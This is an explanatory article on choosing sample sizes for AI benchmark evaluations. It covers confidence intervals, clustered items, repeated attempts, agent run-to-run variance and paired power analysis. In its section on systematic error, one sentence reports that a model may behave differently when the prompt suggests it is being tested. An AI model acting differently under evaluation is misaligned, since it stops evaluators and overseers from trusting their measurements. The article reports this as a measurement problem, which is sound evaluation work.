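# Sample Size for Evaluating AI Models Under a Limited Query Budget

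## What a benchmark score estimates and why it varies

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure some ability of an AI model, such as fixing software or answering graduate-level science questions. Each question or task is an *item*, and each item has a rule for scoring the answer. The rule may be an answer key, a set of software tests that the model's code has to pass, or a second language model that grades free text against a written rubric. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it gets right. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that the alternative to benchmarks is anecdotal evidence, such as the impression someone gets from asking the model a few science questions.

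Benchmarks can be expensive to run. MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, has about 12,000 questions. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) cites $9,337 in fees for one evaluation on HELM, a large suite of benchmarks. Each request to a model is a *query*, and an item that the model attempts five times takes at least five queries. The *query budget* is the maximum number of queries an evaluator can make, given limits such as price, time, rate limits or the developer's permission. An evaluator whose budget is too small for the *full benchmark* can run only some of the items.

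The simplest way to choose the items is to draw a *random subset*, in which every item has the same chance of selection and none is repeated. This method favours neither easy nor hard items, so over many draws the average subset score equals the score on the full benchmark. Any single subset may still contain too many easy items, so its score will usually be off by some amount. The evaluator can use statistics to work out how large an error to expect, after deciding what the score is meant to estimate.

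### Two targets

Suppose a model correctly answers 70 of 100 items chosen at random from a benchmark. The 70 percent could be an estimate of two different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the model's performance on the items in the benchmark, a finite list that anyone with enough queries could run in full. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential items similar to those in the benchmark, nearly all of them unwritten.

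Running every item in a benchmark removes the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy that comes from choosing a subset. Generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the benchmark is itself one sample of the questions its makers might have written, and another set of equal quality would have given a somewhat different score.

The right target depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a driving test whose questions the authorities publish in advance. The candidate only has to know those questions, so the finite list is the right target. Most people who read a benchmark score care about the ability behind it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the items of any benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions.

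That is a strong assumption, and Wu and colleagues avoid it because curated benchmarks often include adversarial and edge cases and need not represent any wider population of user queries. They instead estimate the model's score on the benchmark's finite list of items. Their guarantee holds however the list was chosen, but their conclusion applies only to that list. Miller's approach supports a conclusion about the wider population, which is usually what people want, but only if the benchmark's makers chose items in a way that resembles random sampling. Querying the model more cannot show whether they did.

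Comparing two models on benchmark accuracy can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them on generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the results of running 22 models on three benchmarks, notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the benchmark has too few questions to establish that the model would also be better on another set of the same kind.

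### How far off a score is likely to be

The *standard error* is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the true value. For items scored right or wrong, with one answer per item, Miller's formula for the standard error is √(share correct × share wrong / number of items). For 70 correct out of 100, that is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points.

This figure applies to the wider population of questions. The error in estimating accuracy on the full benchmark is smaller, and it shrinks further as the subset includes more of the benchmark's questions.

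A *confidence interval* turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, which here gives roughly 61 to 79 percent. The 95 percent describes the procedure rather than any particular interval. If the evaluator drew a fresh 100 items many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 percent of those intervals would contain the true value.

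The formula also requires the items to be independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 mathematics problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten.

### Variation between questions and between answers

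Ask a language model the same question twice and it may be right once and wrong once, because it normally picks its words partly at random. A score therefore varies for two reasons: questions differ in difficulty, and answers to one question differ from attempt to attempt. If variance is the average squared distance from the mean, the two parts simply add up:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between answers to the same question

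Two tests with the same average score can have very different splits between variation within questions and variation between questions. The NIST models averaged about 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", a set of word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on any given table question than on any given fallacy question, and the table questions differed more from one another.

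Miller considers an idealised case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance between repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6. If the evaluator runs every item in a 100-item benchmark, these variances give the following standard errors.

| Answers per item | Queries | Standard error for the 100 items themselves | Standard error for the wider population |
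|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.1 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 200 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 2.9 points |

Collecting enough repeated answers reduces the uncertainty about the model's score on the 100 items to almost nothing. But the standard error for the wider population of questions can't fall below 2.9 points, because the evaluator still has only 100 questions. With a budget of 200 queries, asking 200 different items once each gives a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 4.1 for asking 100 items twice each. An evaluator interested in the wider population is therefore better off using new items while any remain. Repeats make sense once the items have run out, or when items are hard to write and answers are easy to collect.

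Temperature is the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers, and at zero the model should always choose its most probable next word. Miller advises against changing it to reduce variance. On true/false questions with the same even spread of difficulty, a question the model used to get right 60 percent of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40 percent question becomes one it always gets wrong. The variance between repeated answers to the same question vanishes, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is therefore unchanged, and averaging over repeated answers can no longer reduce it.

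Wang found a similar pattern in real data. When models were compared on CRUXEval, a code-reasoning benchmark, most of the variation came from differences between answers to the same question at a temperature of 0.8, and from differences between questions at 0.2. The total variation was similar at both temperatures. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that outputs still vary at that setting, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

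### False positives, false negatives and power

Evaluators usually want a score to help them make a decision, and they can err by accepting a model that falls short or by rejecting one that is good enough. Suppose a buyer wants a model whose true success rate on the full population of items is above 60 percent. The buyer tests the model on 100 random items and accepts it if it gets at least 69 right.

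A model whose true rate is exactly 60 percent will get 69 or more by luck about 4 percent of the time. Accepting it would be a *false positive*, or Type I error, because the buyer would conclude that the model's true rate is above 60 percent when it isn't. A model whose true rate is 70 percent will fall short of 69 about 37 percent of the time, and rejecting it would be a *false negative*, or Type II error. *Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Here the power to detect a ten-point advantage is 63 percent.

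The model with 70 correct answers passes by one item. Raising the pass mark would make false positives rarer but false negatives more common. Reducing both at once requires more items.

Miller's worked examples use a 5 percent chance of a false positive and 80 percent power. Both figures are conventions, and an evaluator who fears one error much more than the other has good reason to change them. The buyer's test reaches 80 percent power only if the model's true rate is about 72 percent or higher. That gap of 12 points is the test's *minimum detectable effect*, the smallest true difference it detects with the chosen power. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the power calculation in reverse, where the evaluator starts from the number of items available and works out the smallest difference they can detect.

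### Errors that more items do not cure

Everything so far concerns chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows. Systematic error shifts scores in the same direction in every sample, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the error.

Bad grading is the easiest case to quantify. Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields, so the standard error of a score is at most one point. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts checked the items, with language models as an additional check. They passed 668 items as originally released, repaired 1,143, and could not resolve the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the verified version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer key had been wrong. A two-point margin of error for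 a score on all 2,500 original items would therefore account for chance error but omit a grading error several times as large.

Contamination means that a model met the items, or their solutions, during training. It can make benchmark accuracy unreliable as evidence about new questions, even when the count of right answers is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports both contamination and faulty tasks in a set of 500 programming tasks that experts had already screened for faults. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve and found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent. Because the audit selected tasks that o3 struggled with, that rate should not be applied to the other 362, but the roughly 82 faulty tasks it found are 16 percent of the benchmark. OpenAI also probed three models,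 one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how large each effect is.

A benchmark can also be clean and correctly graded but lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is meant to measure. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define that ability in advance and to justify their choice of tasks. Even well-regarded tests give some reason for concern. On GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between how hard the question writers had rated an item and how hard it was for the 22 models. Different things may be difficult for people and for models, or the writers' ratings may have been poor.

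The test set-up can introduce systematic error too. NAAIMES notes that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, and that a model may behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested. Adding more items would not reduce either error.

### Five jobs for a score

Systematic error aside, the number of items needed depends on the purpose of the evaluation. NAAIMES recommends that evaluators use power analysis where possible to set this number. To do so, they must first specify what the test has to detect.

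A hundred items *measure* one model to within about nine points, which may be enough for a rough impression. Whether the same hundred can *compare* two models depends on how often their results differ, since items that both get right or both get wrong don't help separate them. *Ranking* twenty models involves 190 pairwise comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive. *Testing a threshold*, such as a level of ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards, is easy when the model is far from the threshold but can take an enormous number of items when it is close. To *rule out a failure*, the evaluator hopes to see no failures, but a model that fails once in every hundred queries on average still has a 37 percent chance of getting through a hundred without one.

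## How many items are needed to measure one model

An evaluator who wants to know a model's accuracy to within five percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, needs about 384 randomly drawn items. The figure comes from running the standard-error formula backwards. Let p be the model's true accuracy, n the number of items and e the margin of error on either side of the score. The margin is z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence:

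e = z√(p(1−p)/n)

Solving for n gives:

n = z²p(1−p)/e²

The evaluator doesn't know p beforehand. But p(1−p) is largest at p = 0.5, so a sample size chosen by assuming 50 percent accuracy is large enough whatever the true accuracy is.

| Margin of error at 95% confidence | Items if accuracy is 50% | Items if accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 384 | 138 |
| ±3 points | 1,067 | 384 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,457 |

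Because the formula squares e, halving the margin takes four times as many items. Raising the confidence level to 99 percent increases z to 2.58, so a five-point margin takes about 660 items. An evaluator who expects a score near 90 percent can plan with the right-hand column, but risks getting a wider margin than planned. If the model turns out to be 60 percent accurate, 138 items give a margin of eight points instead of five.

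These figures are for accuracy on the wider population of questions. They assume independent items and one answer to each.

### When the benchmark itself is the target

Someone who only wants the model's score on a particular benchmark can manage with fewer items. If the benchmark has N items, the number required falls to:

n/(1 + (n−1)/N)

GPQA, the set of science questions that includes GPQA-Diamond, has 448 items. With the finite population correction, estimating the full-benchmark score to within five points takes about 207 of them instead of 384. A three-point margin takes 316, and a one-point margin takes 428. The correction reduces the sample much only when the sample would otherwise be a large share of the benchmark. For MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 questions, it lowers the number from 384 to 372.

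The correction treats each item's result as fixed, so the 207 items estimate the score from one complete run, and a second complete run would give a slightly different score. If the evaluator wants the average over many runs, the correction should apply only to the variance between questions, not to the variance between answers to the same question. Qiu separates the two this way. GPQA would then take about 300 items for a five-point margin in Miller's idealised case, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions.

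### Small samples and scores near 100 percent

The precision formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell-shaped normal curve. The approximation can be poor with few items or with a score close to 0 or 100 percent. If a model gets 48 of 50 items right, the usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 90.6 to 101.4 percent, and its upper end is an impossible score. If the model got all 50 right, the estimated standard error and the width of the interval would both be zero.

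The trouble is that the usual method computes the standard error from the observed score. The *Wilson interval* computes it from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead, and keeps every candidate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. An accuracy of 87 percent, for instance, has a standard error of 4.8 points on 50 items. The observed 96 percent is 9 points away, or 1.9 standard errors, so 87 percent stays in. Writing s for the observed share correct, the limits are:

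(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1−s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Two other intervals are common. The *Clopper–Pearson* or exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly. It excludes any accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5 percent of the time. A *Bayesian* interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each accuracy seemed before the test, and updates it with the results. The usual prior treats all accuracies as equally plausible.

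| Method | 95% interval for 48 correct out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 90.6% to 101.4% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 86.5% to 98.8% |

The normal interval's lower limit of 90.6 percent is a more serious error than its upper limit of 101.4 percent. The lower limit is four points too high but looks plausible, whereas readers can see that a limit above 100 percent is impossible.

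Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue against using the central limit theorem on evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated 200 tests for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the results, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated confidence even in tiny samples, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

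How much this matters depends on the model's true accuracy. With 100 items and a true accuracy of 50 percent, the normal interval contains the true value 94.3 percent of the time, which is close enough for most purposes. At a true accuracy of 98 percent, it does so only 87 percent of the time, mostly because the model has a 13 percent chance of a perfect score, which produces a zero-width interval. Bowyer and colleagues' average includes both kinds of case because they drew accuracies evenly from the whole range.

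Others accept the normal approximation more readily. Wang treats it as adequate above about 100 questions, and Miller recommends it for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works well with thousands of questions. They give no cut-off because the right one depends on the data, and they note that the alternatives take a line or two of code and perform no worse on large samples. For a single score on independent items, that seems to settle the choice in favor of the alternatives. A Bayesian interval depends on its prior, but when Bowyer and colleagues simulated models that were mostly strong or mostly weak, the uniform prior still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation.

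A better interval doesn't make up for a small sample, though. With 48 correct answers out of 50, the Wilson interval is still more than 12 percentage points wide.

### Related items count for less

Many benchmarks contain groups of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one problem in several languages. A model that misreads a passage may get all of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information about the model than ten questions about ten passages.

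The loss depends on the group size m and on the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. Grouping multiplies the variance of the score by the *design effect*:

1 + (m−1)ρ

Grouping loses no information when ρ is zero, but when ρ is one, every item in a group gives the same result, so the whole group provides only as much information as one item. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent items that would provide the same information.

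After collecting the results, an evaluator can account for grouping with a clustered standard error. For every pair of items from the same group, the evaluator multiplies their scores' distances from the average score. The product is positive when the model scored above average on both items or below average on both. The sum of these products is divided by n², where n is the number of items, and added to the square of the ordinary standard error to get the square of the clustered standard error. Miller compared the clustered and ordinary standard errors on three benchmarks using Anthropic models. The last column below shows the number of items divided by the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the ordinary one.

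| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (maths problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions on passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

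DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but only about a third of the effective sample size. On MGSM, which has each problem in ten languages, Miller's ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28. A five-point margin on such a benchmark would take about 1,360 items (136 problems in ten languages) instead of 384.

In Qiu's measurements, ρ varied widely between benchmarks. It was about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, which has many variants of each maths template. A hundred problems from ten templates therefore give about as much precision as 13 independent ones, and an ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true score only 51 percent of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, ρ between tasks from the same code repository was only 0.037. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 random ones. Spreading the 40 over eight repositories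 lost no precision, but it shifted the average score by three or four points, because picking repositories with equal probability over-represents the small ones.

Clustered standard errors are also unreliable when there are too few groups. Qiu tested a similar method, resampling whole repositories, on sets of 40 tasks. The 95 percent intervals contained the true score 53 percent of the time with two repositories and never with one, because a single repository gives no information about how repositories differ. Bowyer and colleagues likewise found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow in small simulated tests, where only a Bayesian model of the groups did well.

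The missing information can come from earlier results. Qiu estimated ρ from other data and widened the ordinary intervals to match. The widened intervals contained the true score 93 to 98 percent of the time. For SWE-bench Verified, the published results of ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3 percent, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The textbook design effect alone was less accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, it understated the growth in the standard deviation by 13 to 21 percent, because it doesn't account for how much of a small pool of templates a well-spread sample covers.

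### New items or repeated attempts

A budget of B queries can go on many items with one attempt each, or on fewer items with several attempts. Let V be the variance between questions, σ² the average variance between answers to the same question, and K the number of attempts per item. With n items, the variance of the score is V/n + σ²/(nK). Since B = nK, this equals:

(K·V + σ²)/B

Extra attempts only make this larger, so one attempt per item is best as long as new items cost nothing extra. In Miller's idealised case, V is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6, and a budget of 400 queries gives these results for the wider population:

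| Items | Attempts per item | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |

Pooling, or treating every answer as an independent result, is an easy mistake to make here. It would give all three rows a standard error of 2.5 points. Miller warns against pooling. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give a pooled formula of this kind for their confidence intervals, although they separate the two sources of variance when they discuss how to divide a budget. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error from pooling by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. The pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for the wider population of problems. For the 99 problems themselves, they were about twice the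 correct width, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as random variation.

Zhou and colleagues also calculated that even unlimited attempts at each problem would narrow the interval for the wider population by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent for the model that gained most. On about 80 percent of the problems, a model either passed all five times or failed all five times, so averaging had little variation to reduce. They used a fairly low temperature of 0.3, and the gain would probably be larger at higher temperatures or with more problems of middling difficulty.

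New items are not always free, however. Someone has to write them, check the answers and, for agent tasks, build the environment. Suppose each new item costs c_q and each attempt c_r. A budget of C then buys C/(c_q + K·c_r) items, and the variance of the score is:

(V + σ²/K)(c_q + K·c_r)/C

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One is V·K·c_r, which grows with every attempt, and the other is σ²c_q/K, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

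K = √(σ²c_q/(V·c_r))

In Miller's case σ²/V is 2. If an item costs eight times as much as an attempt, the best number of attempts per item, K, is √(8 × 2), or 4. This cuts the variance by a third compared with spending the same money on items with one attempt each. Two or eight attempts per item would give a variance only 11 percent above the minimum. Zhou and colleagues derived the same formula and measured a σ²/V of about 0.28. With that value, two attempts per item are better than one only if an item costs more than about seven times as much as an attempt, and five are best when it costs about 88 times as much.

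The formula requires a value for σ²/V, which one attempt per item cannot provide. Zhou and colleagues suggest a pilot with two or three attempts per item. The estimate will be rough, but the formula takes its square root, which reduces the effect of the error. Estimates should also come from the answers to each item, not from the spread of total scores across runs. In Wang's simulation of five runs of 100 coin-flip items, the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual items.

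An evaluator who has run the whole benchmark and still has queries left need not repeat every item equally, because repeating an item that the model always gets right adds no information. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes attempting every item a few times, then allocating further attempts in proportion to how much each item's results varied. If the first stage has only two attempts, though, about half of the items that the model has a 50% chance of getting right will give the same result both times, so they will look stable and get no further attempts.

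Repeated runs can also show how precise a score already is. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of each task would agree, one run per task gives the exact score for all 4,400 runs, but the evaluator can't know this from single runs. Their method uses 880 queries to run every task once and another 220 to run randomly chosen tasks a second time. If few of those pairs disagree, a narrower interval is justified. In 15 of 16 tests on recorded LiveCodeBench results, the intervals were narrower on average than those from spreading 1,100 queries at random over all the planned runs, with a median reduction of 30.6 percent.

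Prompt wording is another source of variation. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that differences between items accounted for about 80 percent of the variance in scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. The best plan there was to use all the available items before varying the prompt.

For multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first, Miller recommends scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, if the evaluator can see that probability. One query per item is then as good as unlimited repeats.

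### Agents on long tasks

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Agent benchmarks tend to be small because their tasks are hard to build. MLE-bench, for example, consists of 75 machine-learning competitions. At 50 percent accuracy, one attempt at each of 75 tasks gives a margin of about 11 points for the wider population of tasks. If difficulty were evenly spread, unlimited attempts at each task would reduce the margin only to 6.5 points, and reaching five points would take at least 128 tasks.

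Agents' scores also vary a good deal from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three models, each with two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its tools), on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperature settings, for 60,000 attempts in all. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points.

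One of those agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, averaged 34.4 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single run therefore measures its average on these 500 tasks to within 2.9 points, and ten runs to within 0.9. If the 500 tasks are treated as independent, the margin for the wider population of tasks is 4.2 points with one run and still 3.1 with ten. The run-to-run spread is a poor basis for estimating this wider margin because every run uses the same tasks. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, an agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, because they are based on that spread alone.

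A model's total score can stay steady across runs even when its results on individual tasks change. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five identical runs of a mid-range coding agent, whose score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. On 16 of the 32 test scenarios, the agent passed in some runs and failed in others, but these changes largely cancelled out in the total. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of operations research, an agent attempted 107 tasks three times each and solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes a task on which the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679, although every run began from an identical state.

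The best number of attempts per task on an agent benchmark depends on the agent as well as the tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks that involve tools. Differences between questions accounted for 30 percent of the variance for GPT-4o on the hardest level, so σ²/V was about 2.3. They accounted for 77 percent for GPT-5 on the easiest level, so σ²/V was about 0.3. If a task costs eight times as much as an attempt, the best number of attempts is four for GPT-4o on the hardest level and two for GPT-5 on the easiest. More attempts would be justified if each task took an expert a week to build, and fewer if each attempt were very long and expensive.

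Repeating a task many times can measure performance on that task very precisely. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times. They scored each program by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The typical standard deviation was 0.0107, which gives a margin of error of about 0.021 for a single run and 0.003 for the average of 52. But when they tried the finished programs on flights from a later year, only a third of the improvement over the starting program remained. The 52 runs precisely measured performance on one task and one year's data, but they did not measure how good the agents are at machine learning.

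Answers still vary at a temperature of zero, and small differences grow over a long task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured standard deviations above 1.5 points for some agents at that setting. In one example, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The wording of the next step then differed slightly, the agent searched different places, and one run succeeded while the other failed.

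Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity being measured. With a simpler scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's average fell from 31.4 percent at its recommended temperature to 20.4 percent at zero, while Devstral-2's barely changed. Scores can also rise. In Miller's example, a model's chances of answering true/false questions correctly are spread evenly from one-third to one, so it averages 67 percent at the normal temperature and 75 percent at zero. If users will run the model at its normal setting, a score at zero doesn't measure the performance they will get, even if it varies little between runs. Evaluators can't always choose the temperature; Zhou and colleagues could not set it for OpenAI's o4-mini.

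The usual sample-size arithmetic still applies to a small agent benchmark when models solve some of its tasks and not others, even if hard tasks are worth more than easy ones because nobody solves them by guessing. Wang grants that a single success on a famous open problem would be convincing, but a model will almost certainly fail at such a problem, and the evaluator then learns almost nothing. Wang suggests that if benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, evaluators will have to learn more from each attempt than whether it passed, as a human interviewer does by looking at how the candidate reached the answer.

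## How many items are needed to tell two models apart

Suppose one model's true accuracy is 70 percent and another's is 73 percent. An evaluator who gives both models the same items needs about 1,740 items to detect the difference, if one model is right and the other wrong on 20 percent of them. With separate items for each model, the evaluator needs about 3,550 per model. Both figures assume 80 percent power and a 5 percent chance of declaring a difference, in either direction, between two equally good models. They also assume that the items are drawn independently from a wider population of questions, and that a model answers each item once, either correctly or incorrectly.

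### Why the same items help

If both models answer the same random subset and it is unusually hard, both scores drop and the gap between them changes little. If each model gets its own subset, one subset may be easier, and the evaluator can mistake the resulting gap for a difference in ability.

*Paired analysis* takes the difference between the two models' scores on each item and then averages the differences. If A and B are the scores on an item, the variance of the difference is:

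Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same items, and it removes more variance as that tendency grows. If the models are tested on separate items, the covariance is zero. Pairing doesn't remove the randomness in each model's answers to a given question, because that randomness is independent between models.

### The disagreement rate

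When items are scored right or wrong, the difference on an item is 1 if only the better model is right, −1 if only the weaker model is right, and 0 otherwise. Let δ be the true difference in accuracy, and let d be the *disagreement rate*, the share of items that exactly one model gets right. The squared difference is 1 on every disagreement and 0 on every other item, so its average is d. Variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

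Var(A − B) = d − δ²

The standard error of the measured difference is therefore √((d − δ²)/n). To limit false positives to a share α, the evaluator declares a difference only if the measured one is at least z_α/2 standard errors from zero. To keep false negatives to a share β, the true difference must be another z_β standard errors beyond that line. So δ has to equal z_α/2 + z_β standard errors, which gives:

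n ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)²(d − δ²)/δ²

For a two-sided 5 percent test with 80 percent power, the two z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. In the opening example, n is 7.85 × (0.20 − 0.0009)/0.0009, or about 1,740. If the models answer separate items instead, the variance is 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.73 × 0.27, or 0.407, and each model needs about 3,550 items.

The paired test takes 3,480 queries in total, and the unpaired test takes 7,100. If the evaluator already has the older model's result on every item, the paired test takes 1,740 new queries.

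| True difference | Items if models disagree on 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,841 | 15,690 | 23,539 |
| 2 points | 1,954 | 3,917 | 5,879 |
| 3 points | 864 | 1,736 | 2,608 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 |

The evaluator has to choose δ before the test, and a sensible choice is the smallest difference that would change the decision. A buyer who would switch models only for a five-point improvement has no reason to pay for a test that can detect a one-point improvement.

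### Predicting the disagreement rate

Two models' total scores put only loose limits on d. Models with accuracies of 70 and 73 percent could disagree on anywhere from 3 to 57 percent of items. A small pilot or earlier item-by-item results can narrow this range. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of 0.99 between the rates at which pairs of models agreed on the validation and test sets of SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark.

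Without such data, an evaluator can use typical values. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.3, the 70 and 73 percent models would disagree on 29 percent of items, and the evaluator would need about 2,490 items to tell them apart. At 0.7, they would disagree on 12 percent, and about 1,070 items would be enough.

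Wang compared all pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of either model. At 70 percent accuracy this gives 0.21, so the example's 20 percent is typical. It is also about half the unpaired variance, so pairing roughly halves the number of items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found a similar saving in 40 comparisons among five small open models, where the unpaired requirement was typically 2.15 times the paired one. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, whose sample-size formula is in fact paired.)

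But the rule can be far off for closely related models. In Kotawala's counts for ten leading models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, neighbours in the ranking disagreed on 0.4 to 26 percent of items. The top two, calme-3.2-78b and calme-3.1-78b, were 1.2 points apart and disagreed on 3 percent, so detecting their gap takes about 1,700 items. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz were further apart, at 1.9 points, but detecting their gap takes about 5,800 items because they disagreed on 26 percent.

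Standard power calculators can also mislead. Many handle only unpaired tests, so a user may try to adjust for pairing by multiplying the result by one minus the correlation. Kotawala shows that for accuracies of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.30, this gives 515 items with two popular calculators, G*Power and R's pwr package, when the correct number is 1,028. The calculators return the number of items per model in a two-sample test, and the adjustment then omits the second model's share of the variance.

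### The smallest difference a benchmark can detect

With a fixed number of items, right-or-wrong scores and small differences, the minimum detectable effect is approximately:

δ ≈ (z_α/2 + z_β)√(d/n)

With 20 percent disagreement, 500 items can detect a difference of about 5.6 points, and 100 items one of about 12.

*PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, applies this formula to its 322 items, with a stricter false-positive rate of 1 percent. Its top five systems disagree on 3.6 percent of items on average, so the smallest detectable difference among them is about 3.6 points, which is more than the largest gap between them, 2.8 points. For a single language, with about 26 items and 25 percent disagreement, the smallest detectable difference is 34 points. The gap between two systems can't be larger than their disagreement rate, so at that rate 26 items can't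 reliably detect any difference, and *PolyRoute* does not rank systems by language.

Miller's general formula also covers graded scores and repeated attempts:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)²(ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' average scores on a question. For each model, σ² is again the variance between answers to the same question, and K the number of attempts per item. With one right-or-wrong answer per item, the sum in the second bracket is d − δ². Solving for δ gives the minimum detectable effect:

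δ = (z_α/2 + z_β)√((ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/n)

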